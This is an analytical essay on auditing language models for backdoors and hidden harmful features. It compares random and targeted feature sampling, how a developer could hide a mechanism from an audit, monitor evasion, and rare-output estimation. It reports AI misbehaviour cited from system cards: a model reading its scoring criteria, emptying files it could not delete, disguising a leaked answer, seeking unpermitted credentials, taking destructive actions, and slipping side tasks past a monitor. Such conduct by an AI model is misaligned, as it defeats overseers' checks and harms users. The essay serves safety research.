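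The defender can train fresh copies of the function on small random samples of its behaviour. Most of these samples contain none of the altered inputs, so most copies learn the original behaviour. The defender rejects an input if most copies disagree with the function on it. With unlimited computing power, this works reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the allowed functions can fit. A fast version exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists for general circuits, which can express any efficient computation.

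Christiano and colleagues also give a defence for decision trees that examines how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, ending at a leaf that holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, few of them reach a very deep leaf, meaning one that comes after many questions. A change to the tree that affects hardly any inputs must involve such a leaf in the original tree or the altered one, so the defender can flag inputs that end at an unusually deep leaf. This defence is closer to a feature audit than retraining is, but nobody has a comparable test for large neural networks.

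These defences flag a suspicious input while the model is running, but a feature audit has to find the mechanism before anyone supplies the trigger. The defences also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate during training and stops when it no longer sees signs of training. They acknowledge that nothing would make the trigger random in that case.

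Another positive result, from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), concerns attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training process and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install.

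Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger rule that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together with the easier rule and stayed at chance with the harder one. But an auditor who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no labelled triggers to learn from. Kaneko notes that in practice these come from adversarial testing or analysis after an incident. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the model's weights directly.

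### Freezing the model before the draw

The auditor can make hiding harder by keeping the dictionary and the sample secret until the developer can no longer change the model. A developer who learns which 3,000 features the auditor will check, and can still change the model, can put the harmful mechanism among the other 1,997,000. The chance of detection then falls from 0.15% to zero. A developer who knows only the dictionary can look for a harmful mechanism that the dictionary leaves out.

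Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. The IAEA glossary also describes "freezing" material, or isolating it until inspectors can measure it. For a model, the developer could first register a coded fingerprint of the final weights, as Karamuk and colleagues have data owners do. The auditor would then train a dictionary with a new random seed, register the dictionary too, and use a public source of randomness to choose the sample. The test prompts should stay secret until the developer has registered the weights, so that the developer can't train the model to behave well on them.

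A new seed makes the dictionary harder to predict, since two dictionaries for the same model may share fewer than half of their features. But the opponent can train many practice dictionaries before handing over the model and choose a mechanism that appears in few of them. If it appears in a tenth of dictionaries, the auditor's chance of drawing it is 0.015%. A new seed doesn't help the auditor find a mechanism that no dictionary captures.

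The developer should preserve the training data and records along with the weights. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might let a defender detect a trigger despite obfuscation, but they leave this question to further research. A matching fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the model since registration. If the developer fine-tunes the model after the audit, the new version needs its own dictionary and random draw.

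## Searching for suspicious features instead of sampling at random

Random sampling is hard to evade because it doesn't depend on assumptions about where a harmful feature might be. For the same reason, it will almost certainly miss a mechanism that consists of only a few features. Developers who examine their own models mostly use targeted search instead. They inspect features they already have reason to suspect, such as those linked to a worrying concept or those that show unusual activity while the model misbehaves.

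### Starting from worrying concepts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes such a search in detail. The company offered this model only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They listed concepts to look for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task as intended). An automated process built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find features matching each concept. The researchers also added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

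During the later stages of training, the researchers regularly sampled transcripts of the model's work and recorded the highest activity that each listed feature reached. They flagged a transcript if this peak was in the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. They then reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

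The threshold leaves many transcripts for the later stages to sort. If training transcripts resemble the reference set, each feature flags about 1% of them. If the features peaked independently, a list of 50 would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of all transcripts. The later stages have to remove nearly all of these and could remove a harmful one by mistake.

The search found episodes that someone reviewing only the final output could easily have missed. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. This solved the task, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model planned it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction it represented as moral could encourage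 other misbehaviour.

Feature activity can also suggest that an action was innocent. In one session, an early version of the model wrote a database query that was too broad and revealed an answer it was not supposed to read. No worrying features were active as it wrote the query, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted that answer but widened the margin of error so that it would not look suspiciously precise.

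### When a feature's label misleads the search

A search that starts from concepts depends on feature labels, and a label can suggest the wrong effect. In one session, the model looked for login credentials that it had no permission to use. When the researchers amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, they expected more of this behaviour but got much less, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the behaviour, this time because the model didn't consider looking for credentials. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

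Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the forbidden action and disapproval of it. At low strength it may introduce the idea of the action, and at high strength it may trigger a refusal. An auditor who tested only one strength could therefore classify the feature as either a cause of misbehaviour or a safeguard against it.

Pleasant-sounding directions can be harmful too. The researchers took coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and cut them off just before that step. They had the model continue from there while they amplified directions for a wide range of emotions and character traits. Amplifying "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while amplifying "frustration" and "paranoia" did the opposite. A search limited to worrying concepts would have missed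 the harmful effect of the calm emotions.

### Starting from bad behaviour

Developers can also start with something the model did and then look inside it for an explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, examines transcripts already flagged for the model's behaviour, using a tool that puts activations into words. The analysis found cases in which the model knowingly made things up, and others in which it recognised a test without saying so. The card uses this analysis to check how reliable the behavioural evidence is, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

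Other investigations begin with an incident. In nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) starts from the transcripts of those nine runs. Misbehaviour in a fifth of runs is easy to notice without looking at features, but starting from behaviour is much less useful against a fault that has not yet appeared in any output.

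Transcript review has since become more automated. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an investigator that examines each test transcript with interpretability tools. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for each of several internal states. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the state to a specific choice the model made. For awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the other test results.

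The choice of tool also affects what a search finds. Anthropic used two tools to look for awareness of being tested in Mythos Preview. One described activations in words, and the other measured activity along a direction that separated texts about tests from similar texts that did not mention a test. The two tools' results were only weakly correlated, so each probably missed cases that the other flagged, although some of those cases may have been false alarms.

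### The features behind emergent misalignment

When developers have both a faulty model and an earlier version without the fault, they can search for what changed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers induced it in GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chat models, and compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning.

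Their dictionary had about two million features. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen on a set of test prompts, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000. The paper singles out ten features with strong effects. The strongest represented a toxic persona and was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made their answers less misaligned.

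Without the ranking, random sampling would almost certainly have missed all ten features. The chance of drawing at least one is about 0.5% with 1,000 checks, the number that OpenAI tested by steering, and about 1.5% with 3,000.

But the researchers already knew that the model was misaligned and had the original for comparison. An auditor who receives a single finished model has neither advantage. The ten strong features are also only the ones the researchers highlighted within the top 1,000. The rest of the dictionary may contain others, because a feature could have a strong effect without having become much more active.

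Results from Mythos Preview suggest that this is a real possibility. Anthropic found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activity changed during the later stages of training and what steering it did. A single feature's effect often changed as training went on. Ranking by increased activity may therefore work well for a fault that comes from one short round of fine-tuning, as in OpenAI's study, but less well for one that develops over long and varied training.

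### Why an empty search gives no confidence bound

Suppose an auditor inspects the 3,000 most suspicious features in a dictionary of 2,000,000 and finds them all harmless. The auditor would get the same result whether the other 1,997,000 features were all harmless or all harmful, so the inspection guarantees only that at most 1,997,000 features are harmful.

A random sample of the same size gives a bound of 1,994 because any feature could have been selected, whereas a search could not have selected features outside the top 3,000. Inspecting additional suspicious features leaves fewer uninspected but provides no information about those that remain.

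A failed search can still be good evidence against a particular fault if the auditor knows how often the search finds it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a fault involving ten features, and that the search finds such faults 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability of the fault falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

A clean random sample of 3,000 would lower it only to 9.9%. The search provides much stronger evidence against this fault than the random sample does.

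But the 80% would have to come from tests on planted faults, and the search's success rate on kinds of fault that nobody has thought to plant is unknown and may be zero. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the monitoring was to detect such behaviour had it occurred.

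### Testing a search with a small random sample

An auditor can combine the two methods by inspecting the most suspicious features in full and sampling the rest at random, just as with the most important features. If the auditor uses 300 of the 3,000 checks on suspicious features, draws the other 2,700 features at random and finds them all harmless, the bound is about 2,200, only a tenth looser than for a purely random sample.

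This design doesn't need an importance score for every feature in the dictionary, as a sample weighted by importance does. The auditor can pick suspicious features by any method, including intuition, and can look at the results of the search before drawing the random sample. The bound still holds because every feature outside the search has the same chance of being drawn.

The random draws also test the search. Suppose the list of worrying concepts leaves out a category of harm, and the dictionary contains 5,000 harmful features of that kind. The search might find none of them, but 2,700 random draws would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one. If the check recognised it as harmful, the auditor would learn that the search had a serious gap.

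A small sample can't show that a search missed only a few features. Suppose OpenAI's researchers had also steered the model with 3,000 random features from outside their top 1,000 and found none with a strong effect. Almost 2,000 features with a strong effect could still lie outside the top 1,000, and the ten they highlighted would then be only 0.5% of the total. To show with 95% confidence that the search had missed at most ten, they would have needed about 477,000 random checks. At $1.24 each, the price assumed earlier for 62 paired trials, these would cost about $590,000, which a large developer could afford.

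If a random draw turns up a harmful feature, the auditor can work out why the search missed it, widen the list of concepts and search again. Testing the improved search requires a new random sample, because the auditor designed the improvement to catch what the old sample revealed. The people or programs that check features should also not know which ones came from the search. Otherwise they might examine those features more carefully than the random ones, which would lower the detection rate in the random sample, the part of the audit that provides the bound.

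### A safety case built on suspicious features

Targeted search once had a more ambitious role. In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic published sketches of three possible safety cases for models capable of sabotage. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Grosse did not present the sketches as company policy and acknowledged that none fully dealt with the risk.

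One of the sketches relied on interpretability. The developer would identify features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor them whenever the model was used inside or outside the company. If they became active more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. Features of medium concern would count as a problem only in certain contexts. To test the method, one team would build a misaligned model that tried to misbehave without triggering the alarms.

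To find the features, the developer would explain the entries in a dictionary and observe which ones became active when the model was instructed to misbehave, or when researchers altered its activations to make it misbehave. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how this could work for features of high concern. The proposed rule requires that these features almost never be active in ordinary use, because otherwise the developer would have to withdraw a safe model. But a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and explaining a feature usually requires examples of it being active.

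If a feature is active on one token in a billion, the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used have only about a 1% chance of containing an example of it.

Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways to get more examples. Researchers could train the autoencoder on an earlier version of the model, before safety training, and hope that its features still apply to the later version. They could feed the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. They could also instruct it to behave badly, although a developer would want the model to refuse to carry out a catastrophic plan even when told to.

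Features of medium concern are easier to find. A model may lie harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman, and researchers could use such conversations to identify a deception feature. The same feature might then become active when the model assures a user that code with a hidden backdoor is safe. All these methods assume that a feature found in one setting will respond the same way in another. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to make this likely, but would find it difficult to become highly confident of it.

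Random sampling solves only part of this problem. If a rarely active feature has an entry in the dictionary, a uniform draw is as likely to select it as any other feature, while a search based on activity may never reach it. But the auditor would still need an input that activates the feature.

Grosse had already listed finding such features as an open problem. One proposed solution was a rule that combines several features and might raise the alarm when a feature for carrying out a harmful plan is active but features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. The search in Mythos Preview later made a similar distinction by discarding groups of transcripts that contained fiction, but Claude and human reviewers made these judgements. Features for concealment and manipulation were active in some real sessions with early versions of that model, so an automatic shutdown rule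 based on such features would have been hard to apply. The company used the flags to decide what to investigate, a more modest use than the one proposed in the 2024 sketch.

### Nanda's argument against high reliability

The usual argument for looking inside a model is that a deceptive AI can produce whatever answers people want, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once accepted this argument but rejected it in 2025. He agreed that output tests have deep flaws, but argued that interpretability has equally serious flaws, which its supporters had judged less strictly.

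Some of these flaws come from superposition and from errors in the tools. Another is that an auditor who finds no deceptive circuit can't tell whether the model lacks one or the search missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of the network would be enough to rule one out. Nanda concluded that, without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor output testing would provide highly reliable safeguards for AI systems far more capable than people.

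Nanda suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. By the rule of three, showing this directly at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 realistic attempts at catastrophe, with the safeguards stopping every one. The auditing games so far have involved far fewer models, and the auditors often failed.

Nanda still wanted developers to use interpretability, because its mistakes may differ from those of other tests. Suppose output tests miss one dangerous model in ten, and a feature search catches half of those. Together they miss one in twenty, which is a worthwhile improvement but still far more than one in a thousand. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and now chose specific safety problems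 and measured its progress on them.

One objection to Nanda's comparison is that developers train a model's answers heavily to sound friendly and safe, but put less direct pressure on its internal activity. Internal evidence may therefore be more trustworthy in real products than it appears in experiments, where researchers put little effort into polishing a test model's answers. This advantage would disappear if developers trained models to keep suspicious features inactive, because a model could learn to misbehave without activating them. Anthropic never used feature activity as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, but it sometimes fixed training problems that the search had found, which could put weaker, indirect pressure on the features.

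The strongest reply to Nanda does not require proving that a deceptive circuit is absent. If researchers understood 99.9% of a network, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deceptive circuit it contained. The simplified model would only have to be good enough for useful work, such as supervising more capable models or helping with further research.

Nanda accepted that this might work with a stricter standard of understanding than researchers currently use. The exact strengths of a sparse autoencoder's features can carry information that the features' labels don't describe, so running the model on the autoencoder's reconstruction does not guarantee that only understood processes remain. Harmless-looking rules of thumb could also combine into something dangerous. Another critic pointed out that existing explanations covered at most about 20–50% of even the small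 parts of networks they addressed. The reply therefore describes a way interpretability could become highly reliable, but researchers can't yet carry it out.

Nanda made an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI researchers could inspect every feature in detail. Nobody would have to guess where to search, but the inspectors could still share blind spots, and they would miss any mechanisms not in the dictionary.

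## From harmless features to a harmless model

Suppose such a team of AI inspectors checked all 2,000,000 features in the running example, made no mistakes and found every feature harmless. To conclude that the model itself is harmless, the auditor would need three more things: a limit on how much each feature can contribute to harmful behaviour, a rule for combining the contributions, and a reason to think that both hold for the inputs people will actually use. If contributions simply add up and feature i never contributes more than cᵢ, then

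harm on input x ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N, for every input x in use

In practice, the limits may be too loose, the contributions may not add up, and the inputs may differ from those in the audit.

### Small contributions can add up

Every check passes some features whose effects are too small to notice. Suppose each of these features can add one millionth to the model's logit for a harmful answer, the score that sets the odds of that answer. Adding 1 to a logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Two million such features acting together would add 2, multiplying the odds of the harmful answer by about 7.4.

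Sparsity helps, because only active features contribute. If each feature's effect is at most a millionth, the total for 300 features active on a token would be at most 0.0003. But no affordable check can measure effects that small. Sixty-two harmless paired trials show only that a feature causes harm in fewer than 10% of trials, and adding up that bound for 300 features gives more than 100%, which is no limit. To keep the total below 1%, the auditor would have to show that each of the 300 features causes harm in fewer than 0.0033% of trials. By the rule of three, that takes about 90,000 clean trials per feature. At two cents a trial, checking the whole dictionary would cost $3.6 billion.

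Effects can also cancel. If each of the two million effects were equally likely to raise or lower the score, their sum would typically be about 0.0014, some 1,400 times smaller than the worst case. But an auditor who assumes cancellation will be wrong if training or an attacker has made the effects push the score in the same direction.

### Joint effects that differ from the sum

Adding contributions is only correct if the later layers are linear, and they are not. Suppose a later neuron outputs a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative, where a and b are the activities of two features. The output is 1 if both activities are 1, but 0 if one is 1 and the other is 0. An auditor who activates one feature at a time therefore finds no effect from either. If the auditor instead starts with both active each time and removes just one, the output falls from 1 to 0 whichever is removed, so the two measured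 contributions add up to 2 even though the output was only 1.

Real networks behave this way too. Mishra found that removing features together helped a forecasting model, even though removing them one at a time had harmed it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways of searching for inputs that make small language models produce a rare token. One method uses a linear approximation to score each input token separately, and the other accounts for interactions between tokens. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models being less linear and more sensitive to these interactions.

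Later layers can also amplify a small disturbance. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced the activations in one layer of Llama 3 8B with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and tracked the error through the following layers. When the replacement was at layer 4 or 8, the error grew sharply within one or two layers. With the replacement at layer 4, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the original model's less than 1% of the time. When the replacement was at layers 24 to 30, the error hardly grew, and at layer 30 the top predictions matched 67% of the time.

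Limiting a feature's effect in its own layer therefore does not by itself limit its effect on the output. The auditor would also need to limit how much later layers can amplify that effect, and the worst-case limits for each layer multiply. If each of 28 later layers could at most double a disturbance, the auditor could guarantee only that it would grow to no more than about 268 million times its original size.

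### Inputs that the audit did not cover

A feature that stays inactive throughout the audit may still matter later. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal recorded which features of a Llama 3 8B dictionary were among the 64 most active on inputs totalling 280,000 tokens of web text. The recorded set covered 97.8% of the dictionary, yet 24.7% of new inputs from the same source used at least one feature outside it. With eight times as much text, that share fell to 0.3%, but 372 features were still missing from the set, and different kinds of input might activate them more often.

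Familiar requests can also produce unfamiliar behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models that would answer them. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording.

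The effect of a change in inputs has a simple limit. Let p be the probability of harm on the audit's inputs, and suppose that no input is more than r times as common in use as in the audit. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful inputs then gives

probability of harm in use ≤ r · p

If the auditor has shown that p is at most 0.1%, the limit becomes meaningless once r reaches 1,000. If some input had no chance of appearing in the audit, r has no finite value.

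Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible input at least a tiny probability, in the hope of catching models that behave well only during training. Such a distribution makes r finite but possibly enormous, so p would have to be extremely small. Showing that p is this small requires either a proof or a way to estimate probabilities far too low to measure by ordinary sampling.

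### Proving performance from a mechanism

A proof can cover every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used their understanding of small networks to shorten such proofs. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the input. The head gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, then copied to the output whichever number had the most weight.

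The most direct way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 17 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues therefore proved that if a model of this type is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three distinct numbers each, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. To shorten the proof further, they replaced groups of cases with the worst case in each group. They tried 102 strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

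| Proof strategy | Calculations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also replace groups of cases with their worst case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention calculation | 2 million | 31.6% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. Even the second strategy allowed for errors on up to 4.7% of inputs, nearly 60 times the true rate of 0.08%. For proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter when the model's attention calculation was closer to its simplified description.

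In these proofs, the calculation gives a valid lower limit for any weights the network might have, so a mistaken interpretation weakens the guarantee but never makes it false. A feature audit lacks this protection, because an auditor who misreads a harmful feature may let it pass.

The main obstacle was having to allow for the worst case. The matrix that determines the head's attention has one dominant direction, about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest changes little. But that matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with guarantees for the typical case.

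The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, has since developed typical-case methods. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating a network's average output from its weights without running it on any inputs. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average of each activation, how the activations vary together, and some measures of how far they are from a bell curve. It leaves out terms that are usually negligible in wide networks.

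On simple networks with random weights, 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the new method's squared error was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method's advantage was greatest for rare events. With computation equivalent to 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. The new method's typical error was below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

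The result is an estimate, not a guaranteed limit, and so far it works well only for random weights. Training and tampering both give the weights a structure that makes effects add up instead of cancelling out. Wu and colleagues expect that finding this structure would require a record of how the weights were produced.

### Certifying a model through its dictionary

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal set a more modest goal, which is to certify that a dictionary preserves enough information to stand in for the model's real activations. They run the model on the reconstruction, using only features that appeared in an earlier body of text, and limit the original model's average prediction error, or loss, as follows:

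L(original) ≤ L(substitute) + g + Δ·η

Here g is the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction, and η is the share of inputs that need a feature outside the earlier set. Δ is the largest possible difference in loss on any input, which is about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. The researchers estimate these quantities on new text and add a margin for sampling error.

The certificate is informative only if the limit is below about 17 bits, the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. With the autoencoder at layer 30 and 10,000 test inputs, the limit was 7.9 bits, while the original model's measured loss was about 5.3. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the limit would stay above 17 bits however much text the researchers tested. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between layers, so this pattern depends on the model and its autoencoders. The researchers kept only the 64 most active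 features in every autoencoder, whether or not it was trained to work that way, which may have made some reconstructions worse.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the certificate concerns average prediction, not what individual features mean or cause. Measuring the original model's loss directly gives a tighter limit of 5.5 bits, so the certificate adds only information about the dictionary. The certificate has almost no bearing on rare harm, because behaving differently on one input in a million would change a model's average loss by at most 0.000017 bits. Even at layer 30, the substitute preferred a different next token about a third of the time, so showing that the substitute is harmless would not show that the original is.

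### Sampling behaviour directly

An auditor can avoid the problem of combining features by sampling the model's behavior instead of its features. A transcript shows the joint effect of every feature, including those missing from the dictionary.

Anthropic sampled transcripts at random to check whether Claude Mythos 5.1 was sandbagging on tests of dangerous abilities. It drew 500 from tests of whether the model could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, and 300 from cybersecurity tests. The 500 weapons transcripts came from a version trained without safeguards, because the normal version tends to refuse such requests. A grader model rated none of the 800 above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. One scored above 2 for strange behaviour in general, because the answer had degenerated into gibberish.

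If we treat these as two clean samples, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of sandbagging of 0.6% in the first set of tests and 1% in the second. Both limits apply only to those tests and to sandbagging that the grader would recognise. If the grader recognised half of all cases, the limits for all sandbagging in those tests would double to 1.2% and 2%.

A separate test gives some reason to doubt a grader's detection rate. Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitoring model. With the most effective instructions, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16–17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning and in about 25% when the monitor could not. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments.

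Even so, 500 clean transcripts support a more useful claim than 3,000 harmless features. The 0.6% limit from the transcripts is looser than the audit's 0.1%, but it applies to the rate of harmful behaviour rather than the share of harmful features in a dictionary.

Transcripts are much less informative about rare failures, especially when testers collect only one answer per prompt. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, their judge model flagged at least one answer as harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these flags may be mistakes, and Angell and colleagues list the judge as a possible source of error. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless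 answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer in 63% of sets of 10,000 harmless answers.

If one in a million answers were harmful, a service that gives a billion answers a day would produce a thousand harmful ones daily. An auditor using plain sampling would need about three million transcripts, all free of harmful answers, to show that the rate is no higher than that.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

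Importance sampling makes the rare event more common, then corrects for having done so. The auditor draws answers from an altered distribution q instead of the model's own distribution p and uses the identity

P(harm) = average over x drawn from q of h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. If the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in a million tries and the altered version gives it once in a hundred, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of an answer.

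Angell and colleagues create the altered version by steering the model's activations towards unsafe answers. An automatic search chooses the steering strength, because too little steering produces few harmful answers and too much produces answers that the original model would hardly ever give. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

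They also used the estimates to predict the worst case among new prompts. If a share F of prompts has a probability of harm below some threshold, then n new prompts include at least one above it with probability 1 − Fⁿ. Estimates from 30% of their reworded requests gave reliable predictions for the other 70%, but both groups came from the same source, so the test did not involve a different kind of input.

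Another approach leaves the model unaltered and puts more computation into some unfinished answers than others. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers in parallel and pause at intervals to group them by the model's internal activations. They copy answers in groups with few, drop some from groups with many, and adjust the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. One unfinished answer with a weight of 1% might become ten copies with weights of 0.1% each, which then continue differently. The estimate is unbiased even if the activations are a poor guide to harm, though it then varies more from run to run.

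All these methods need to find at least one harmful output. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need one and instead extrapolate from the activations on ordinary inputs. The best of these splits each activation vector into two parts and assumes the parts vary independently. It can then combine the first part from one input with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

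The researchers compared the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method had 65,536 runs to estimate how often a given token would be the model's first choice on random inputs of a certain type, such as strings of Spanish words. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion runs per test, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling, which would almost always have returned zero.

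Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation could be useful, because searching for an example is sometimes hopeless. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random would give the right probability. But the same assumption of randomness would cause an auditor to miss a trigger that someone had planted.

The comparison made all the methods look better than they were, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and returned zero. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

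Parulekar and Liu propose a third method, which splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and makes varied copies of them. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation did better. A safety auditor would usually prefer an overestimate to an underestimate, but neither method guarantees an overestimate. Some of the new method's estimates were far too low because its fitted distribution did not match the real distribution of activations.

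These methods are worth using when harm is rarer than about 1 in n, where n is the number of samples the auditor can draw, and when something inside the model indicates which outputs are closer to harm. If 1% of answers are harmful, a few thousand ordinary transcripts will measure the rate well with fewer assumptions. If harm depends on a secret phrase, the search may have no signal to guide it until the whole phrase is in place. Importance sampling would then probably return zero, but this would not put an upper limit on the rate of harm, as a sample of ordinary transcripts with no harmful answers would.

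Using the wide distribution that Wu and Hilton suggest would require estimating probabilities far too small for current methods. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so choosing 20 tokens at random gives any particular prompt a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. Generating the prompts with a language model helps, but at Llama 3 8B's average loss of 5.3 bits per token, a typical 20-token prompt still has a probability of only about 10⁻³². The smallest probability in the benchmark is 10⁻⁹. Harm that many different prompts can trigger would be more likely, and so easier to estimate, than harm that depends on one exact wording.
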